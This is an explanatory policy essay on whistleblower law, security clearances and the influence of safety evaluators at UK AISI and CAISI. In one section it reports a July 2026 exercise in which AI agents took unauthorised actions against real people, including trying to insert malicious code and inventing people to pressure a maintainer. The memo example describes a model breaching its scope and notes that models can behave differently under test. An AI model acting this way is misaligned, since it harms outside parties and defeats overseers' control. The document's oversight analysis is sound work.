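Congress can do more than an inspector general. A committee can demand documents, question officials in public or in secret, and propose to cut the project's funding. But Congress rarely moves quickly, and committee members may have supported the project.

The route for classified information depends on where the evaluator works. A civil servant outside the intelligence agencies can give some classified material to Congress, as long as it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods and no intelligence agency classified it. An employee of an intelligence agency such as the NSA has to follow a 1998 law:

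1. She takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
2. The inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, she can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions for doing so securely.

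The 1998 law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The project's leaders could say this describes her complaint exactly, since they agree with her about the test results but disagree about the risk.

The deadlines are also not always met. An intelligence official filed a complaint in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, but congressional leaders did not see it until February 2026. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it.

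The congressional route may become more useful in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Chairs can usually issue subpoenas, which members of the minority cannot do alone. But party leaders have not decided whether a special panel will handle AI, so a worried evaluator might not know which committee to approach.

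### Protection depends on the employer

Two people could run the same test on the same model, in the same room, and have quite different rights.

| Worker | Main law | Who handles a retaliation complaint | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant, for example at CAISI | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | The Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | An appeals court can review the board's decision |
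| Intelligence employee, for example at the NSA | Section 3234 of Title 50 | An inspector general, then possibly a panel of three others | None under this law |
| Employee of an ordinary federal contractor | Section 4712 of Title 41 | The agency's inspector general, then the head of the agency | A jury trial if the agency refuses a remedy or takes more than 210 days |
| Contractor on intelligence work | Section 3234 of Title 50 | An inspector general, then possibly a panel of three others | None under this law |

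The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants, but the officials who enforce it also answer to the president. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and the Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide cases for about six months that year because it lacked a quorum.

Most researchers in a state project might be contractors. Section 4712 protects contractors who report misconduct to Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing the contract, or a manager at their company who is responsible for investigating it. It does not protect them if they go to journalists. The law began as a pilot programme in 2013, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A separate, similar law covers Pentagon contractors.

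Both contractor laws exclude reports about the work of intelligence agencies. If the NSA ran the AI project, a company's researchers could therefore lose the right to a jury trial. It is also unclear whether any of these laws protects someone for using a dissent channel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel calls the question "untested", and a watchdog group has recommended that Congress settle it by amending the Whistleblower Protection Act.

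### "A substantial and specific danger"

Most whistleblowers report that someone has broken a rule or wasted money. The evaluator would probably have to rely on another category in all these laws, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She needs a reasonable belief that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. A belief is reasonable if a sensible outsider who knew what she knew could reach the same conclusion.

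But she must reasonably believe that the danger is substantial and specific, which courts judge by how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The courts developed this approach in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to protect Washington's parks and monuments. She could point to particular places and an existing staffing shortage, and she eventually won.

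The evaluator can give a good answer only to the question about severity. She might put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, while an equally qualified colleague puts it at 0.01%. She can't say when the harm would happen, because it may come from a later model that this one helps to build. A court could easily call her fears speculative, even though few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing.

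Hastings-Woodhouse points to an alternative in which the law would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The evaluator would then have to explain why the model's behaviour could contribute to a disaster and how telling someone might help, but would not have to show that the disaster was likely or imminent.

This test is very broad, since almost any complaint about an advanced AI project might reduce some risk slightly. A disgruntled employee could use it to fight a deserved dismissal. Congress could limit the damage by applying the test only to reports to an inspector general, the safety board or a committee with the right clearances. A mistaken report to one of these would waste some time but reveal nothing to a foreign government.

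Safety staff at private companies have had the same difficulty. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower law did little for them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. This suggests another remedy for a state project, which is for Congress to write the project's pause thresholds into law. An evaluator could then report that the project had ignored a threshold without having to prove how large the danger was.

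### Losing a clearance

An agency can get around many of these protections by revoking the evaluator's security clearance. Without it, she could no longer enter the building or read her own reports, so the agency could dismiss her for being unable to do her job.

The navy dismissed Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, after denying him a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the navy had followed the proper procedures. The board could not review whether the navy was right to deny the clearance, because judging who might reveal secrets is a task for the executive branch.

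Congress has since banned agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. The evaluator can appeal within her agency and then ask for a panel of inspectors general, which can recommend that the agency restore her clearance. Courts still generally refuse to review the merits of a revocation, though they hear some constitutional claims. The government used Oppenheimer's official advice against him in his clearance case, which shows why a scientist might worry about this.

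In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or leaking intelligence. They reportedly included Vinh Nguyen, one of the NSA's leading experts on AI. Trump had also revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. A federal judge provisionally blocked that decision in December 2025, so a court may intervene when a president openly singles someone out. A revocation would be much harder to challenge if an agency quietly cited a foreign relative or an old debt as the reason.

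### Reclassified policy posts

In February 2026 the government's personnel office, run by Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force, finished a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career officials who influence policy. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. The president decides which posts to move into it.

Officials in these posts can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if their agency dismisses them. The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes policy-making posts, so the Office of Special Counsel could not take up their complaints. Their agencies must instead write and enforce their own rules against retaliation, so an agency accused of retaliation would judge the complaint itself.

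The administration argues that an elected president needs officials who will carry out his policies, and that dismissing a bad one takes far too long. The rule forbids agencies to hire or fire these officials for their political loyalties, but a safety adviser who uses test results to recommend against deploying a model could still lose protection. An evaluator who only runs the tests might keep it.

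### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would bar employers from punishing AI workers, whether employees or contractors, for reporting certain problems to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior. These problems include violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal a leading AI system, and failures to respond properly to a danger.

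A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, along with twice her lost pay and her legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to make her give up these rights. Such contracts have silenced people before. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

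The bill would also help with disputes about motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, someone in her position would need to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

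The bill has two weaknesses for a state project. It keeps the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so the evaluator would have the same trouble as before. It also defines an employer as a person or organisation engaged in commerce, without mentioning federal agencies, so it would probably cover a contractor's staff but not civil servants on the same project.

Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate committee responsible for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by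 early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Officials in the United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of a government department, so its evaluators are civil servants. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets them claim compensation if the department punishes them for a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem, including that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered".

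This wording may be no better for AI than the American wording. In a 2003 case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. An evaluator who feared a 2% chance of catastrophe would fail that test. The Act also excludes staff of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, who can take concerns to an independent counsellor but cannot sue under the Act.

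A British official also loses the Act's protection if making the disclosure is a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, officials and government contractors can go to prison for up to two years if they reveal certain information, such as defence secrets, without authority and the disclosure is damaging. For intelligence staff, and anyone else a minister formally notifies, revealing information about intelligence work without authority is a crime even if it does no damage.

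A defendant cannot argue that the disclosure served the public interest. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2002 in the case of former MI5 officer David Shayler, partly because he could have raised his concerns through official channels. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that Parliament add a public-interest defence and create an independent commissioner to investigate such concerns, but the National Security Act 2023 included neither.

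### Leaking is a different legal matter

No protected channel in the United States or Britain allows staff to give classified material to a journalist. Under the US Espionage Act, a person who reveals national defence information without authority can go to prison for up to ten years on each count. American courts do not accept good motives as a defence. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received a sentence of five years and three months for sending a news site one classified report about Russian election interference.

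The law is different for unclassified information. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights to save money. The government dismissed him, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favour in 2015. The Whistleblower Protection Act removes protection only if a statute forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. Only an agency's regulations had barred MacLean's disclosure, but he would have lost if the information had been classified.

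The evaluator's legal position would therefore depend on both what she revealed and whom she told. As a civil servant, she might be able to tell a reporter in general terms that the project had ignored its safety staff. If she handed over the classified test results to prove it, she could go to prison, even if she had already tried every official channel without success. Resigning first would make no difference, because the duty to protect secrets continues after the job ends.

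## How can safety staff influence a programme from inside?

Safety staff influence decisions mainly by discovering something about a model and persuading the person in charge to act on it. Most will never file a formal complaint or vote on a training run. Their influence depends on where they work. UK AISI, the British testing institute, has a large staff and easy access to the prime minister's office, while its American counterpart, CAISI, lost two directors between April and July 2026.

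### Working at UK AISI

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director (Beaumont, 2025).

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become AISI's research director and later its chief scientist. He wrote *Reflections on AISI* as he prepared to leave after about two years. He had assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, and now calls this "a bad take". Company teams have the best access to frontier models, but he thinks habit and some groupthink confine them to a narrow range of approaches.

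In Irving's first few days, the government asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments. Sixteen AI companies signed these in May 2024, promising among other things not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had defined themselves. Irving says he has seen many other cases of research informing important policy choices, mostly out of public view. He also found that the bureaucracy got easier over time, because officials gave more freedom to teams that had used it well. He was recruiting his successor when he wrote this, so he had a reason to be positive.

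UK AISI has also made a serious mistake, which it described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026 its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused.

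This activity began on 25 July. The security team noticed it on the 28th, when data left the system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as they usually did in cyber tests. Errors in some of the task instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI, which specialises in AI risk, admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

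### Working at CAISI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. AP calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director of CAISI in April 2026. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed his exit on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).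 The head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI has had much better access to models than one would expect from its budget. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let it test models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

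However, CAISI's staff can mostly no longer publish what they find. In June several officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the matter in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI and UK AISI still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, so the ban was not total at first.

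In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Being closer to decision-makers could give them more influence, but one of their two supervisors there had reportedly stopped CAISI's publications. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee has advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still ignore its advice.

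### Which decisions changed?

Both institutes have produced many findings. It is much harder to show that anybody made a different decision because of them.

| Work by safety staff | What happened afterwards | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Irving checked the wording of the Seoul Commitments in 2024 | Sixteen companies signed | His own account, which does not say what he changed |
| UK AISI found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2025 | Developers made fixes | Fairly good: the institute worked on the problems with the developers, though the claim comes from its director |
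| UK AISI investigated its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026 | It stopped related tests, tightened internet access and began building live monitoring | Strong: its report connects each change to the incident |
| CAISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's restricted models in June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifted export controls after about two weeks | Timing, and Anthropic's statement that CAISI approved of the safeguards |
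| CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks | They published the result | No known decision |

The export-control case would be the most impressive example if CAISI's tests caused the change. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers found the company's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic was also negotiating with the government at the time, and a favourable result is easier to act on than an unfavourable one. The case doesn't show whether CAISI could have kept a model off the market against the administration's wishes.

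The best-documented change is one UK AISI made to its own tests, which the people who found the problem could fix themselves. When another organisation has to act, the testers need some way to influence its decision. CAISI has one through an agreement, described by NIST, to support the evaluation of AI models when federal agencies buy them. A developer could lose sales because of a bad result.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute's findings will inform policy, but this is a statement of intent. Much of the real influence may be secret, as Irving says, but outsiders can't tell secret influence from no influence.

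### Recruiting technical staff

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) argues that a single recruit can matter a good deal, because some American offices with important AI duties have only a handful of people working on AI, or none. Horizon places technical experts in federal offices, so it has an interest in saying this, but its details are persuasive. The national cyber director's office, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June AI order, has a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI specialists. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

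The government has several ways to bring people in. Horizon runs a fast-track fellowship, the US Tech Force is recruiting about 1,000 technologists for temporary posts, and a planned reserve would keep vetted experts on call. Security clearances are the main cause of delay. Intelligence posts can take a year or more to fill, but much of the work at CAISI and the Energy Department is unclassified, so a researcher could start there while waiting for a clearance.

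UK AISI attracts recruits mainly through access to government. Its recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), promises "direct lines to No. 10". In the United States, the Burns affair probably deters recruits, because someone considering leaving a company for CAISI has to wonder whether officials will hold the old employer against them. When governments hire from companies, those companies also lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

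### Methods with some evidence behind them

The best-supported method is to agree on thresholds before the results arrive. In a comparable case from medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials of heart treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. After 2000, researchers had to declare their main measure of success in advance, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a benefit. Other changes may have contributed, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer look at the data and then choose a measure that made the treatment look effective.

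A team that wants to deploy an AI model can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad test result as unfair. The evaluator should therefore ask the responsible official to agree in writing, before the test, what result would require a delay. Sandia's engineers benefited from a numerical limit that the Pentagon had accepted years earlier. A threshold can still be dropped later, as when Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

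Allies in the legal department can help, because a lawyer can show whoever signs an order that a moral or technical concern is also a personal legal risk. In December 2002 a senior navy investigator told Alberto Mora, the navy's chief lawyer, that interrogators at Guantánamo Bay were abusing a detainee. Mora raised it with the Pentagon's chief lawyer, but nothing changed. On 15 January 2003 he delivered a draft memo describing the methods as possible torture, and said he would sign it that day unless the Pentagon suspended them. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, suspended them within hours.

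Mora's success was temporary. Rumsfeld approved a new list of methods in April, after other government lawyers had produced a more permissive analysis, and nobody told Mora. One case can't show how often objecting from inside works, but this one suggests that an evaluator should build relationships with lawyers and official testers before a dispute, since Mora learned of the abuse only because an investigator trusted him.

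Mora's draft also shows that a written record can influence officials. They can forget or reinterpret a conversation, but they know that an inspector general or a congressional committee may later read a dated memo. Records work less well as warnings: Roger Boisjoly's memo about the space shuttle's seals helped investigators after the Challenger accident but did not prevent it. An evaluator should record what she found, whom she told, what she recommended and what they decided. She should keep all of it in the project's authorised system, because taking a copy home to protect herself could be a crime.

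The evidence for preparing crisis plans is mixed. In 2016 American officials wrote a 69-page guide to handling a pandemic, and the White House reportedly set it aside when one arrived in 2020. Plans seem to need people who have practised them. UK AISI runs crisis exercises with national security officials, and *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts the government could borrow at short notice. The paper also warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when those safeguards matter most. A good plan would therefore include a few measures that tired people could carry out in an hour, such as cutting a model's internet access.

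### Methods that rest on practitioners' judgement

Safety staff need to know who really makes a decision, and an organisation chart can mislead them. According to Horizon, the White House chief of staff reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach in the June order, and an outside adviser, David Sacks, reportedly delayed an earlier version. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until Mythos appeared, and then received a leading role. An evaluator who spent the spring briefing the National Security Council's cyber staff might have been briefing the wrong people, since those staff reportedly weren't central to drafting the order.

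A safety staff member who wants to influence a decision needs to know who will sign it, whose advice that person trusts, and when it will become difficult to change. Knowing this might have helped the Challenger engineers, whose objections never reached the officials who made the final launch decision. She may also have to get to know the signatory's assistant long before she has a complaint.

Another common recommendation is to connect safety with reliability and mission success. Vaintrob advises looking first for measures that help an agency use AI and reduce its risks, because these meet the least resistance. Even a general who doesn't care about alignment in the abstract will care if a planning system conceals its mistakes. The argument is honest as long as safety and mission success coincide.

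Arguing for safety on grounds of reliability does not always work. The agents in UK AISI's exercise broke the rules because they were trying hard to finish the task, so a manager who cared only about completed tasks might have been pleased with them. An evaluator who always argues from reliability may have no argument against a model that is both reliable and dangerous. The project could also respond to her by training the model to stop making visible mistakes without fixing their cause.

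Officials also tend to prefer options to warnings. A busy director who is told only "This model is unsafe" has to work out what to do, and the easiest response is to ask for more evidence. A set of options lets him act immediately and see the drawbacks of each choice. But consumer experiments have found that people often favour the middle of three options, so an evaluator can manipulate his choice by inventing an absurd extreme. Each option should be something the project could actually do. If the evaluator thinks only one is acceptable, she should say so.

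### A memo with three options

In this invented example, a state project plans to let a model maintain software on its internal network from 11 January, at 1,000 runs a day. In November the director agreed that the plan would need his written approval if the model went outside its permitted scope in more than 1% of runs. Testers then saw this happen in 3 of 50 runs.

The observed rate is 6%, but 50 runs is a small sample. The standard 95% interval covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

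1. If the true rate were 1.25%, testers would see three or more breaches in 50 runs only 2.5% of the time. This is the lower end.
2. If the true rate were about 16.5%, they would see three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This is the upper end.
3. Multiplying these rates by 1,000 gives between 13 and 165 breaches a day, with a central estimate of 60.

The evaluator could write:

> To the director of operations, 4 January 2027. We need your decision by 6 January. The model left its permitted scope in 3 of 50 test runs. At 1,000 runs a day we expect about 60 breaches a day, and anything from 13 to 165 is plausible. Even 13 would exceed the 1% limit you approved in November. In two runs the model opened files it did not need, and in the third it tried to change another team's access settings. Nobody had told it to do either. We recommend option B: start a week late, at 100 runs a day, with technical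 limits on what the model can reach. We also ask you to review this on 1 February, when permission to run the model should end unless you renew it.

A table would follow with the costs:

| Option | Breaches to expect | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start as planned | About 60 a day (13–165) | No delay; about 60 staff hours a day on investigations, or eight full-time people | A serious breach gets lost among the trivial ones |
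| B. Start small behind technical limits | About 6 attempts a day (1–17), most of which the limits should block | Two engineers for a week; 19,600 fewer runs by 1 February | The model finds a route that nobody blocked |
| C. Retrain and test again first | None while the model is out of use | About four weeks and 28,000 runs | Retraining hides the behaviour in tests without removing it |

The estimate of investigation time assumes an hour for each breach. Option B loses 7,000 runs in the first week and 900 a day for the next 14 days. In return, the project gets some useful work and observes 1,400 real runs. If the rate stayed at 6%, the interval would shrink to roughly 5–7%.

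The memo should also say what would change the decision. If any action gets past the technical limits, staff should stop the model at once. On 1 February, the director could allow 1,000 runs a day if a retrained version has completed 300 test runs without a breach. A model that breaches the limits in 1% of runs would pass that test only about 5% of the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and should say so if the model will control anything important.

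These figures account only for chance variation. They are reliable only if the tests resemble real use, but a model might recognise a test and behave differently, and an artificially hard test can provoke more breaches than ordinary work would. The figures also count every breach equally, although the attempt to change access settings matters more than the unnecessary files. If such a change could do permanent damage outside the project, option C would be the better recommendation.

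The director may still choose option A, perhaps because foreign hackers are attacking the network and the repairs can't wait. The memo will then show that he knowingly accepted about 60 breaches a day. That record gives him a reason to think carefully, and gives the evaluator a clear starting point if the actual number turns out to be 150 a day.

### Staying or leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving things (voice). Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first. A safety team could lose its best critics this way and raise fewer concerns each year.

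Exit also achieves less when the organisation affects everyone, because an evaluator who leaves a dangerous AI project is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought this gave people a reason to stay and push for change, but it can also become an excuse for staying too long.

Officials excused their silence about the Vietnam War by saying that they needed to keep their influence for something even more important. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the White House during the war, called this the "effectiveness trap". George Ball, the under secretary of state, spoke out repeatedly, but his colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. His dissent let him feel that he had done his duty and let them feel that they had listened, but it did not stop the war from escalating.

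The case for staying is strongest where few people are doing the work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even about ten staff who take misalignment seriously could reduce the risk considerably at a careless AI company, mainly through measures that need few resources and that their colleagues would tolerate. He was writing about companies, but many government offices have fewer than ten AI specialists of any kind, and losing one could leave an office with nobody able to read a safety case critically.

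The evaluator should therefore compare herself with her likely replacement. If she would win three disputes out of ten and her replacement would win two, her staying means one more dispute is won. If the project would leave the post empty, her staying means three more are won. The post could well stay empty, as CAISI still had no permanent director nearly four months after Fall resigned.

A safety researcher has to weigh her influence inside the project against the credibility she lends it. Officials might tell Congress that independent experts had examined a model without mentioning that the experts objected. Her presence would then make a dangerous decision easier to defend. She can reduce this danger by insisting that her written objection be attached to the decision whenever it is passed on. If managers refuse, and keep citing her team's involvement in public, she may be adding more to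 the project's credibility than to its safety.

A threat to resign can work when several important people make it together over a specific demand. In March 2004 the US Justice Department concluded that part of a secret NSA surveillance programme had no legal basis, but President George W. Bush renewed the programme anyway. James Comey, the acting attorney general, Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, and several colleagues prepared to resign. Losing so many senior officials in an election year would have been hard to explain, and Bush agreed to changes after meeting Comey and Mueller. Within four months, however, the NSA resumed the main activity it had suspended, this time with a secret court's approval.

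A junior evaluator has much less power on her own, as Joseph Rotblat's silent departure from the Manhattan Project showed. A public resignation may have more effect. AP reported that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned in September 2026 and warned of AI's dangers. But the public was also learning about AI agents breaking into computer systems at the time, so the resignation may not have caused the changes. Someone leaving a classified project would have to omit most of the details that make such a warning convincing.

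### Deciding the conditions in advance

People adjust to bad situations gradually, so an evaluator should decide what would make her resign before she is under pressure. The argument is the same as for setting thresholds before a test, although nobody has tested it on resignations. She might write down these conditions when she joins:

- Someone alters or withholds her team's results before they reach the person making the decision, and nobody corrects this after she reports it.
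- Managers order her to sign a safety statement that she believes is false.
- The project passes an agreed pause threshold without a written decision by the responsible official.
- She loses access to the models or the decision-makers for three months, while the project continues to claim that her team is checking its work.
- Over the course of a year, the project rejects all her important recommendations and she can't name a decision that her work improved.

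The list does not include losing a single argument, because an evaluator who resigned over every rejected recommendation would soon have no influence, and the director will sometimes be right. The last condition guards against the effectiveness trap by making her look for actual results instead of counting meetings.

A safety employee who has set conditions for resigning should show them to a colleague who has the right clearance and will tell her honestly when one has been met. Before resigning, she would normally use the formal channels and tell the responsible official exactly what would persuade her to stay. She should also ask a lawyer with the right clearance what she may say afterwards, and hand over her unfinished tests so that her departure does not create a new danger. If the problem is a single manager, she might be able to keep working on the same risks by transferring to an inspector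 general's office or an outside testing body.
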